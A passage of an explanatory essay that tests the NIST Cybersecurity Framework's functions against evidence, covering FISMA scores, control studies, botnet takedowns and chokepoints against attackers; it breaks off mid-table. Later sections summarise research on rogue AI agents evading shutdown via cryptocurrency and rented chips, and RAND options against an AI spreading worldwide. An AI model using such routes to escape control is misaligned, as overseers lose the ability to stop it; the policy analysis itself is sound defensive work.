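Federal agencies receive scores by function. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), each agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog, must judge every year whether the agency's security programme is effective. The inspectors have organized their questions by CSF function since 2016. Their joint council, CIGIE, describes the method in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024).

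An inspector general gives each question, or metric, a maturity level from 1 to 5: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, or optimized. Inspectors combine these levels into a rating for each domain, such as security training, then for each function, and finally for the whole agency. Until 2022 a domain's rating was the most common level among its metrics. Since 2023 inspectors have based ratings on averages.

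The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, counts level 4 as effective, but inspectors have some discretion. For example, an inspector may call an agency's programme effective because the agency has been fixing its weaknesses, even if it averages 3.4 on the core metrics and 3.7 on the supplemental ones.

The newest government-wide figures by function cover fiscal years 2020 to 2023, before Govern existed. The table gives average levels, and its last column gives the change for all agencies over that period.

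| Function | All agencies | 24 largest agencies | Smaller agencies | Change, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 2.98 | 2.86 | 3.02 | −4.7% |
| Protect | 3.26 | 3.07 | 3.34 | +1.3% |
| Detect | 3.09 | 2.96 | 3.14 | +11.0% |
| Respond | 3.49 | 3.58 | 3.45 | +3.8% |
| Recover | 3.07 | 2.83 | 3.16 | +11.6% |

No function averaged level 4, though Respond came closest. CIGIE attributes the fall in Identify to trouble with supply chain and risk management. Inspectors only began to count the supply chain metrics towards their ratings in 2022, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test.

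About 60 percent of all agencies had effective programmes in these years, but that figure mostly reflects the smaller agencies. According to GAO, 15 of 23 large civilian agencies had ineffective programmes in fiscal year 2022.

By fiscal year 2025 inspectors were rating 25 metrics across all six functions. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) rated its agency at level 4 overall, with 19 metrics at that level. The Department of Health and Human Services fell short of level 4 in every function, and auditors rated its programme "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the Small Business Administration earned the top level for incident response but missed the standard in its nine other domains.

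These scores mostly measure how an agency manages its security. To reach level 4, an agency has to measure how well its policies work and use the results to change them. CIGIE ran a regression to see whether the function scores predicted the inspector's overall rating, but inspectors build that rating from the function scores.

Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023, up from 29,319 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). Yet four of the five function scores rose between 2020 and 2023. Good scores may not prevent attacks, attackers may have tried harder, or agencies may have noticed more of what was already happening. We can't tell from the totals how much each of these contributed. Inspectors are also supposed to consider reported incidents when they rate an agency, so a low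 score may be a result of incidents rather than a sign that they were likely.

### Which controls reduce incidents

The best evidence on outcomes concerns particular controls. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) analysed a compulsory official survey of Israeli firms with more than ten employees. Of the 2,500 firms surveyed, 2,020 replied, and the analysis covered the 993 that knew about a government directive on cyber defence. Each firm reported which of 20 controls it had and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Forty-six percent reported having to handle one.

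In a plain regression on these data, each extra control is associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for firm size and industry. This is probably because firms buy controls after an attack, and firms with more to steal buy more of them.

Gandal and colleagues tried to get round this with an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many controls a firm has but affects its incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive, which the government had issued in June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Firms that said they had used 15.8 controls on average, and 42 percent of them had an incident. The other firms used 14.7 controls on average, and 49 percent had an incident. If the directive affected incidents only through the controls, each extra control reduced the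 share of firms with an incident by about six percentage points. Adjusting for size, industry and internet use lowers the estimate to 4.7 points.

The authors also looked at six basic controls together:

- a strong password policy (PR.AA-01)
- two-factor authentication, the second login check from the wholesaler's case (PR.AA-03)
- up-to-date software (PR.PS-02)
- software that the manufacturer still supports (PR.PS-02)
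- encryption of data, files and email (PR.DS-01 and PR.DS-02)
- tools that detect and respond to malicious software (mainly DE.CM-09)

Five of the six belong to Protect and one mainly to Detect. For large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, having all six lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80 percent to 42 percent.

The 38-point drop is a big effect but a very uncertain one. The two-sided p-value is 0.09, and a 95 percent interval would run from a drop of about 81 points to a rise of about five. The paper treats full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm. Such a firm probably also configures its systems more carefully, in which case the method would attribute some of the benefit of that care to the 20 controls. The paper argues that any error is more likely to understate the controls' benefit, because some firms may have implemented the directive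 only after an attack. Its measure of incidents also includes failed attacks that a security team had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm, too few to study losses.

The study is relevant to the CSF because Israel's directive is based on the framework. NIST (2020) reports that the Israeli methodology "adopts" it. The results are therefore weak evidence in favour of guidance based on the CSF, though the firms did not score themselves by function.

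In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organizations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Both researchers hold positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims data appear in the review. They could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies measured different things, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked high.

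Reducing the attack surface (everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit) came first, and installing security updates quickly came second. Academic work gives the first result some support, since large companies with more open ports (the numbered channels through which computers accept connections) showed more signs of intrusion.

The table gives some of the effects that Woods and Seymour collected. Every figure comes from a company with a commercial interest in security. Marsh is an insurance broker, IBM sells security services, and Arete, which worked with the research firm Cyentia, sells ransomware response services.

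| Control | Place in the Core | Reported effect | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening systems, such as removing unneeded features | Protect (PR.PS-01) | 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim | Marsh |
| Restricting administrators' accounts | Protect (PR.AA-05) | 2.92 on the same scale | Marsh |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | Detect (DE.CM-09) | 2.23 on the same scale | Marsh |
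| Training staff | Protect (PR.AT-01) | 1.76 on the same scale | Marsh |
| Second login check | Protect (PR.AA-03) | 1.44 on the same scale | Marsh |
| Replacing unsupported software | Protect (PR.PS-02) | Firms that still ran it were 3.69 times more likely to claim | Coalition |
| Fixing critical flaws | Protect (PR.PS-02) | One unfixed flaw went with 33 percent more claims | Coalition |
| Having and testing a response plan | Identify (ID.IM-02, ID.IM-04) | Third-largest reduction in breach costs among 26 factors | IBM |
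| Being able to recover | Recover (RC.RP) | 65 percent paid the ransom, against 84 percent of firms that could not recover | Arete and Cyentia |

Microsoft found that a second login check cut the risk of account takeover by 99 percent, but in Marsh's data it was the weakest of 11 controls. Microsoft was evaluating its own product on individual accounts, while Marsh looked at whole companies, where a few accounts without the check may be enough to let an attacker in.

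Arete and Cyentia found no difference in how often firms with and without backups paid a ransom, although firms that could actually recover paid less often. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organization carries out a control matters more than whether it has the control, which is a problem for anyone who uses the Core as a checklist.

Six of the nine controls in the table belong to Protect, but this does not make Protect the most valuable function, because researchers know much more about some defences than others. They can scan a company's outward-facing computers without its cooperation, so they know much more about open ports and old software than about response plans. There is almost no evidence on Govern. IBM found lower breach costs at firms with board oversight or a chief information security officer, but those factors ranked only 16th and 18th.

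Federal agencies' ratings for configuration settings and for fixing known flaws, which correspond closely to the two strongest controls in these findings, were among the ten lowest in both 2021 and 2023. Both areas belong to Protect, which nevertheless had the second-highest average, partly because it also includes security training, one of the agencies' highest-rated areas. An agency could therefore raise its Protect score by improving its training further, without fixing its most dangerous weaknesses.

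### Why the functions are hard to test

Hajizada and colleagues have data close to what a researcher would need to find out whether covering more functions prevents attacks. They matched 102 American organizations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same line of business.

In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims had products for 1.54 functions on average and the other firms had products for 1.51, which is no real difference. By 2022 the victims covered 2.42 functions and the others 1.93. The attacks had probably led the victims to buy more products, so a researcher who had only the 2022 figures would wrongly conclude that firms with broader defences get attacked more.

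The 2018 comparison suggests that covering more functions did not protect these firms, but it is weak evidence. The study was designed to find out what firms do after an attack. Most of the firms covered only one or two functions, so coverage varied little. The data are also compatible with a difference of a quarter of a function in either direction.

Researchers also see only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. If two companies each suffer ten break-ins in a year, the one with good monitoring might notice nine and the other two. Counting recorded incidents would then make the company that is stronger at the Detect function look four and a half times worse. A company may also keep quiet about an attack it notices, so some of the 102 comparison firms may have been victims too.

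The right measure of success also differs between functions. Backups do not prevent break-ins, so a study that counts incidents would show no benefit from Recover, however much money it saved. To judge Respond and Recover fairly, researchers need to know how large the losses were, and most firms cannot easily estimate that.

Inspectors general have scored more than 80 federal agencies by function for years, so the government may be in the best position to run a proper test. The test would have to compare each agency's scores with its losses in later years, adjusting for the agency's size and how attractive it is to attackers. Outsiders cannot run this test with the data in the CIGIE report, because it leaves out agency names.

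### Choosing a Tier by cost and benefit

Organizations still have to decide how much to spend without this evidence. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) points out that NIST wants organizations to weigh costs against benefits but does not explain how. The paper proposes using Gordon and Loeb's earlier model to choose a Tier, the CSF's rating of how rigorously an organization manages its risk.

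Let *v* be the probability of a breach if the organization spends nothing more, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S(z, v)* the probability that remains after it spends *z*. The net benefit of spending is then [*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*. The organization should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, explains that for two broad classes of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL*/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss.

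Take a company that would lose $10 million in a breach. The figures are invented, and both costs and probabilities are per year.

| Tier | Extra cost over the Tier below | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 40% | $4.0m | none |
| 2 | $0.3m | 25% | $2.5m | $1.5m |
| 3 | $0.5m | 18% | $1.8m | $0.7m |
| 4 | $0.6m | 15% | $1.5m | $0.3m |

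The company should move to Tier 3 and stop, because going on to Tier 4 would cost another $0.6 million and save only $0.3 million. Reaching Tier 3 takes $0.8 million of extra spending in total, well under the model's ceiling of about $1.5 million. Reaching Tier 4 would take $1.4 million, which is also under the ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't show how much the company should spend.

The arithmetic is sound, and the method makes a manager state what a higher Tier is supposed to achieve. But no study supplies the probabilities, and a manager's estimate could easily be wrong by three percentage points. If Tier 3 lowered the chance of a breach to 21 percent instead of 18, it would save only $0.4 million and cost $0.5 million, so the company should stay at Tier 2.

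The probabilities also change as attackers do. In an announcement from his business school, Maryland Smith (2026), Gordon says AI has increased the number and magnitude of cyberattacks. If the chance of a breach at every Tier doubled, moving to Tier 4 would save $0.6 million, just enough to cover its cost. But that assumes each Tier remains as effective as before, and AI attackers may get past some defences much more easily than others.

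## Do the functions cover stopping an attacker outside the victim's own network?

The functions cover very little of this. Respond covers action on a detected incident, which could in principle include action against the attacker's own computers. But only two of its outcomes, RS.MI-01 and RS.MI-02, involve stopping anything, and NIST describes their category as preventing an event from expanding and mitigating its effects. The wholesaler from the ransomware example achieves both once the gang is off its network, but the gang still has its servers and can immediately use them to attack another company.

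### Why companies stop at their own network

American companies have a legal reason to stop at the edge of their own networks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to damage it by sending it harmful code. The Act has no exception for victims. If the wholesaler's security manager logged in to the gang's server to delete the stolen customer records, he could be committing the same kind of offence as the gang. The Act exempts lawfully authorized activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

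Congress has considered loosening this rule. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorized companies to run defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's systems with the owners' consent. It excluded any measure that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a third party's system. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or destroy their own stolen files, as long as they notified the FBI. Neither that bill nor a second version in 2019 passed.

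The rule also protects bystanders, because attackers often work from other people's computers. The machine attacking the wholesaler may be a dentist's router that the gang hijacked, and a company that hit back would damage another victim's equipment.

### Who can act outside it

Police can get permission that companies can't. Since December 2016, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have let a single judge issue one warrant to remotely access hijacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, investigators generally needed a warrant in each district, which was impractical for a botnet.

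Companies can also go to a civil court. Microsoft did so in June 2026 against the people behind StealC, a program that steals passwords from infected computers. It didn't know their names, so it obtained orders against "John Doe" defendants. At the same time, the security nonprofit Shadowserver and a domain registrar worked with police to seize StealC's domains outside the United States, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

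Providers usually need no court order to act on their own computers. If the gang rents a server, the contract normally allows the hosting company to close the account, which it can do without breaking into anything. The same is true of AI companies when someone uses their models to attack others. Anthropic closed accounts in 2025 after it found an espionage campaign using its Claude model.

Closing an attacker's account is interdiction, and refusing to open another for them is chokepoint denial. The second is harder, because the attacker may return under another name or use an account stolen from an honest customer.

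### How long botnet takedowns last

In January 2024 the FBI disabled a botnet of hundreds of routers in homes and small offices, according to the Justice Department (2024). Criminals had infected the routers with a program called Moobot, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had added its own scripts to turn them into a tool for spying. With a court's permission, the FBI used Moobot to copy and then delete stolen data and malicious files on the routers. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, to keep the GRU out until the owners had secured them. The Justice Department described that change as reversible.

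Moobot was still in use after the operation. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, examined a server left open to the internet that held Moobot's source code and records of active attacks. Anyone with the source code can build a new botnet, so this does not show that the GRU has its routers back. But a GRU unit did hijack another network of routers, and in April 2026 the Justice Department announced a second court-authorized operation, this one against the American part of that network.

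In March 2026 the authorities carried out a similar but much larger operation against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, the four had launched more than 300,000 attacks that flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Most of the hijacked devices were products such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, and the operators sold other criminals access to them. The Justice Department said the operation targeted the botnets' domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure.

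Kimwolf survived the seizure. Bada (2026) reported in *Boîtiers Android TV* that version 7 was already running in February, a month earlier, and that it kept its list of addresses on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by thousands of independent computers, so there is no hosting company or registrar that police can order to delete an entry. The botnet also survived an arrest in May.

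Sality had been running since 2003 and was hard to disrupt because it had no central server. Its infected computers passed commands directly to one another in a peer-to-peer network. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike ran a sinkhole against it, redirecting the infected machines' traffic away from the criminals. Defenders generally do this in a peer-to-peer network by getting infected machines to treat the defenders' computers as peers. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domains linked to Sality at the same time, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

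Estimates of Sality's size depend on what people count. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports more than 15,000 infected machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports up to a million at the peak, and more than 11 million internet addresses over the botnet's life. One machine can use many addresses in that time, so CyberScoop's figure of 11 million infected devices is probably too high. CrowdStrike says the operation made Sality irrecoverable, but only three months have passed since the operation.

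Most of these accounts come from the people who carried out the operations, and they do not estimate how many attacks were prevented. There is clearer evidence that attackers often rebuild. Police had to disrupt StealC again in November 2026, less than five months after the first attempt. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reported that Europol and nine countries took part. In December 2023, the FBI cleaned up KV, a botnet that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had used. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, described another network linked to the same group. That network had doubled in size and was looking for newly disclosed flaws within hours.

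One reason is that a takedown often leaves the original weakness in place. In the KV case, SecurityWeek reported that a router's owner could undo the FBI's fix by restarting the router, leaving it open to reinfection unless the owner also secured it. The fix gave the owners some time, but they still had to do work that the CSF does cover, such as replacing outdated hardware (PR.PS-03).

Another reason is that operators often have a spare way to reach their machines. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver took down Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, by cutting all four of its command channels at the same moment. If they had left one open, the operators could have used it to direct the infected machines to new servers.

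### What the CSF contributes to a takedown

Victims are one of the main sources police use to find servers to seize. Two outcomes in Respond help make a victim's evidence usable. Under RS.AN-06 the organization records what its investigators do, and under RS.AN-07 it collects data about the incident. In both cases it has to preserve the records' integrity and provenance, meaning it can show where they came from and that nobody has altered them.

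Suppose the wholesaler copies its logs before rebuilding the file server, and the logs contain the address of a server the gang was using. The company notifies the FBI (RS.CO-02) and shares the logs (RS.CO-03). The FBI finds the same address in evidence from twenty other victims, and a judge issues a warrant. If the technicians had hurried to reopen the warehouse and wiped everything before copying the logs, they would still have eradicated the intrusion, but they would have destroyed the evidence.

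After the Sality operation, Shadowserver began working with internet providers and response teams to find infected machines and notify their owners. An organization that receives threat intelligence from such sources (ID.RA-02) may learn that one of its computers is infected.

The wholesaler can achieve all five of these outcomes even if nobody acts against the gang. The FBI may have more urgent cases, or the server may be in a country that refuses to help. A company's Profile would look the same whether or not anyone acted against its attacker.

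### Chokepoints inside and outside the organization

The Core covers chokepoint denial much better, as long as the chokepoint is inside the organization. An intruder who wants the wholesaler's payroll needs an account with the right permissions, a network path to the finance systems, and usually some way to run its own tools. The company can deny these by limiting each user's access (PR.AA-05), keeping finance on a separate network (PR.IR-01), and blocking unauthorized software (PR.PS-05). It can do this without knowing who the intruder is or needing anyone else's cooperation.

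The gang also needs services that the wholesaler doesn't control. It rents servers, opens email accounts, changes its ransom into ordinary money, and may pay for access to an AI model. To cover these chokepoints, the CSF would need an outcome about what the providers owe to organisations that aren't their customers.

Suppose a cloud company rents ten servers to a customer who uses them to attack hospitals. The customer pays on time and does not damage the company's own systems. The table lists the lines in the Core that come closest to requiring the cloud company to act.

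| Line in the Core | What it covers | Why the cloud company can meet it and keep the customer |
|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-07 | Risks from suppliers and other third parties | The hospitals bear the risk, not the cloud company |
| GV.SC-02 | Security roles of suppliers, customers and partners | It can tell customers to look after their passwords and leave it at that |
| DE.CM-06 | Monitoring external service providers | The customer buys from the cloud company and provides nothing to it |
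| DE.CM-03 | Monitoring staff activity and the use of technology | The purpose is to find threats to the cloud company's own assets, and the ten servers are working normally |
| PR.AA-02 | Checking that users are who they claim to be | The customer may have given its real name |
| GV.OC-03 | Understanding and managing legal requirements | It applies only where a law or contract already creates a duty |

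All ten outcomes in the supply chain category (GV.SC) involve other organizations, but the category deals with harm that reaches an organization through its suppliers. Here the harm passes from a customer, through the cloud company, to hospitals that may have no contract with either. DE.CM-06 has a similar problem. A hospital that stores its records with the cloud company could use it as a reason to watch that company, but it doesn't give the company a reason to watch its customers.

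No subcategory covers a provider's duty to stop customers who harm third parties. A conscientious provider could still read such a duty into DE.CM-03, because "technology usage" is a broad phrase. Many providers do look for abuse of their services, for commercial and legal reasons, but if they stopped, an auditor checking them against the Core would have no subcategory to cite.

GV.OC-03 matters because a law can create the duty that the CSF lacks. For example, the law already requires banks to identify their customers, watch for money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions, even when the crime does the bank no harm.

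### Money as a chokepoint

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton suggests using the same machinery on AI agents. He works in payments operations at the Bank of England and was writing on its staff blog, which doesn't necessarily represent the Bank's views.

His argument starts from what an agent can do with money. It can hire people for jobs it can't do itself, rent computing power to make copies of itself, or buy advertising to influence opinion. Most payments go through a small number of companies, such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, which can see transactions and block them. Denton concludes that withdrawing an agent's access to these systems could serve as "a de facto 'kill switch'". He suggests several ways to prepare for this:

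- registering every digital wallet that an agent controls
- restricting what agents may buy, or capping how much they may spend
- flagging unusual transactions and escalating them
- controlling more tightly the software interfaces through which agents pay
- giving authorities the power, arranged in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

Regulators could relax all of these later if agents turned out to be less dangerous than people feared.

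One of Denton's examples shows how much such controls could miss. A Washington Post journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending cap would have limited the damage from such an agent, but a bank would have had no reason to suspect a $31 grocery order.

Cryptocurrency is the more obvious difficulty. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2026), Marino and Juels argue that banks can freeze accounts and stop payments, but nobody can freeze accounts, reverse transactions or delete smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain and can hold money) on a blockchain. They describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which held a cryptocurrency and promoted it until its holding was worth more than $1 million. If developers also run an agent on a decentralized network, there may be no company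 that can switch it off.

Denton replies that most economic activity still goes through the regulated system, so an agent with cryptocurrency must eventually convert it into ordinary money, and authorities can watch the exchanges where it does so. Marino and Juels also regard exchanges as points of control, but they list three ways around them: exchanges that barely check their customers, stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar), and mixing services that hide where money came from.

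Their claim that nobody can freeze anything is too strong for stablecoins. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze coins held at a particular address and have often done so. This supports Denton's prediction that chokepoints will form even in decentralized networks.

The disagreement depends on whether an agent ever needs ordinary money. Marino and Juels mention x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins for each request. If enough sellers of computing power accept such payments, an agent could earn and spend without using an exchange, and only the stablecoin issuers could stop it.

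An attacker can also steal what it can't buy. The operators of the four botnets that the authorities disrupted in March hijacked their three million devices, and a thief with some of the 6.4 million credentials from the November operation could use other people's accounts. Payment controls would make an attack harder for an agent that buys what it needs, but would do much less about one that steals it.

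### Computing power as a chokepoint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controlling advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, which governments track to keep it away from people who might use it in a nuclear weapon. The controls are meant to keep the chips from "rogue actors", here meaning terrorists and small hostile states, not rogue AI agents.

Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence for each sale, naming the chips and the recipient, and would have to report intended transfers. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption if they notified the authorities of every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips in data centres against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would help them between visits.

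Changes to the chips' firmware, the basic software closest to the hardware, would help the inspectors. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is accurate enough to tell whether the chip is in the right country, and the chip could shut itself down if it isn't. Chips could also need regular permission to keep working, and could block connections to chips not on an approved list. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that these features would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but could not replace export controls.

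These measures would help most against a group that wants to build its own large data centre, and would do little about an attacker who rents chips. A chip in the right country with a valid licence passes every test, whatever the customer is running on it. An attacking agent also needs far fewer chips than the company that trained the model, so the check that matters for renters is the one the cloud company does on its customers, which the Core doesn't cover.

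The remaining chokepoint is access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer, but if the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) become public, anyone with enough hardware can run it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible and recommend stronger security at AI companies to prevent theft by terrorists and leaks by insiders.

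They expect interdiction against rival superpowers instead. A state that feared a rival's AI project would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres or their power plants.

### Three options against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organization, examines what options might be left if all of this failed. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with global reach.

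One option for stopping an AI outside the victim's own network is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse induces a voltage in wires and circuits. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and people would lose much of the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

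Shutting down the internet is the second option, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes by which networks reach one another. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably abroad.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses, and it depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organizations run them, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical of the three. However, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
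- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

All three would do enormous damage to the economy, and none would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. In the CSF's terms, a shutdown is an attempt at containment without eradication, and the people who then had to eradicate the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

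The third option is to use specialized AI tools. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they are speculative. A hunter/killer might be too constrained to win if humans controlled it strictly, but it might become a second rogue AI if they gave it more freedom. Its advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to fight for every computer.

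Vermeer concludes that none of the options is reliable and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. His criteria exclude some measures that would be better in less extreme cases, such as cutting the power to a data centre when the authorities know an AI is running there.

### When nobody knows who the attacker is

Those options assume that the government knows it is fighting a rogue AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They ran the same exercise four times in 2025, with about 50 players in total. Roughly a third were current or former US officials, and most of the rest were analysts. Most runs included people who had held senior government posts. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

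In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | What players wanted to do |
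|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because a government can hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. They therefore gave high priority to finding out quickly who was behind an attack. This point came up in all four runs, though the players were reacting to a scenario that RAND wrote, and the exercise can't show whether any response would have worked.

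The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They named stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolation of data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plans for neutralizing dangerous robots and vehicles. The CSF already covers something close to the first two, under Protect and containment (RS.MI-01) respectively.

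The Core has no outcome for identifying the culprit. Under RS.AN-03 an organization establishes what happened and why, but the root cause can be an unpatched server. The wholesaler can close the flaw and rebuild its systems without learning the gang's name.

### Should the CSF leave this to governments?

There is a good case for leaving this to governments. A company rarely has the intelligence to say who attacked it, and the RAND exercise suggests how much can go wrong if someone acts on a bad guess. Governments have that intelligence more often, and they can negotiate with other states and seek warrants from judges who can refuse them. If a company mistook a criminal for a spy and struck back at a server in China, nobody would review that decision until the damage was done. Companies can't lawfully strike back anyway, so adding it to the framework as an outcome wouldn't help careful companies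 and might encourage reckless ones.

Policy outside the CSF also covers interdiction. The first pillar of the Trump administration's cyber strategy is "Shape Adversary Behavior", and the Justice Department presented the Sality takedown as an example of it. On this view, the CSF should make each organization hard to attack and able to give useful evidence about attacks, and it already does both.

This argument is convincing for interdiction by force or by hacking. It is less convincing for chokepoint denial, because companies hold most of the chokepoints and the CSF is a framework for companies. A government can't watch every rented server, but the cloud company can see its own customers' accounts and close one within minutes, so stopping the attack on the hospitals is as practical for it as making backups.

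NIST could fill the gap without changing the six functions. It could write a Community Profile for companies that rent out computing power, move money or sell access to AI models, and add outcomes such as "reports that customers are attacking others are investigated". Companies would probably resist. One objected in 2023 that even the Govern function would invite regulation. A lawyer for the hospitals could also cite a voluntary outcome about protecting strangers as the standard the cloud company failed to meet.

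## Do the functions cover absorbing the damage of an attack that succeeds?

The functions cover absorbing damage fairly well when it falls on the organization itself. The Core includes backups, spare capacity and a whole function for restoring systems, though it has much less on how people keep working while the systems are down. It has almost nothing on losses that spread to other organizations. Such losses may have made up nearly half the total after the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

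### Four functions share the work

Suppose a hospital wants to be ready for ransomware. Under Govern, it works out which of its services other people rely on, such as emergency care (GV.OC-04), and which outside services it relies on, such as blood testing by a laboratory (GV.OC-05). Under Identify, it ranks its assets by their importance to its mission (ID.AM-05), so that technicians know to restore patient records before the staff newsletter.

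Most of the equipment comes under Protect. The hospital keeps tested backups (PR.DS-11), sets up mechanisms such as a second data centre to keep its systems resilient in adverse situations (PR.IR-03), and maintains enough capacity for the systems to stay available (PR.IR-04).

After the attack the hospital turns to Recover, which has eight outcomes. It starts the recovery part of its response plan (RC.RP-01), chooses and ranks the tasks (RC.RP-02), and checks the backups before using them (RC.RP-03). It considers its most critical work in deciding how to operate after the incident (RC.RP-04). It restores the systems and confirms that they work normally (RC.RP-05), and declares the recovery over (RC.RP-06). Meanwhile it tells staff and partners how the recovery is going (RC.CO-03) and keeps the public informed (RC.CO-04).

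Spreading the work like this makes sense, because nobody can arrange backups or a second data centre after the attack. But it makes Recover alone a poor guide to how well an organization would cope. NIST describes the function as supporting "timely restoration", yet none of its eight outcomes sets a time limit or requires anything to keep working in the meantime. The hospital could therefore achieve all eight even after closing its emergency department for a month.

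The Core deals with paying for the damage only indirectly. GV.RM-04 calls for leadership to give direction on how to respond to risks, and one accepted response is to share the consequences with another party, usually an insurer. No subcategory mentions cash reserves, although a company may need them to survive six weeks without sales.

### Three things that people call recovery

A company that says it is recovering from an attack may mean that staff have found a way to work without the damaged systems, that technicians are restoring those systems, or that it is making changes so the same attack can't succeed again.

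The wholesaler from the ransomware example needs all of these. Its staff can take orders by phone and pick goods from printed stock lists while the file server is locked. Its technicians rebuild the server from backups. The company also closes the flaw in its remote access server, and perhaps replaces that server with something safer.

A company can do well at one of these and badly at another. It might keep operating on paper for weeks and then discover that its backups are useless. It might also restore everything exactly as it was, including the unpatched server, and lose its systems to another gang the following week.

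NIST makes these distinctions in SP 800-160 Volume 2, the engineers' guide with the list of effects on an attacker. The guide assumes that a capable attacker will sometimes get in and stay in, and it defines cyber resiliency by four goals: to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adversity. The table matches each goal to the closest outcomes in the Core, though which are closest is a matter of judgement.

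| Goal | Meaning | At the wholesaler | Closest outcomes in the Core |
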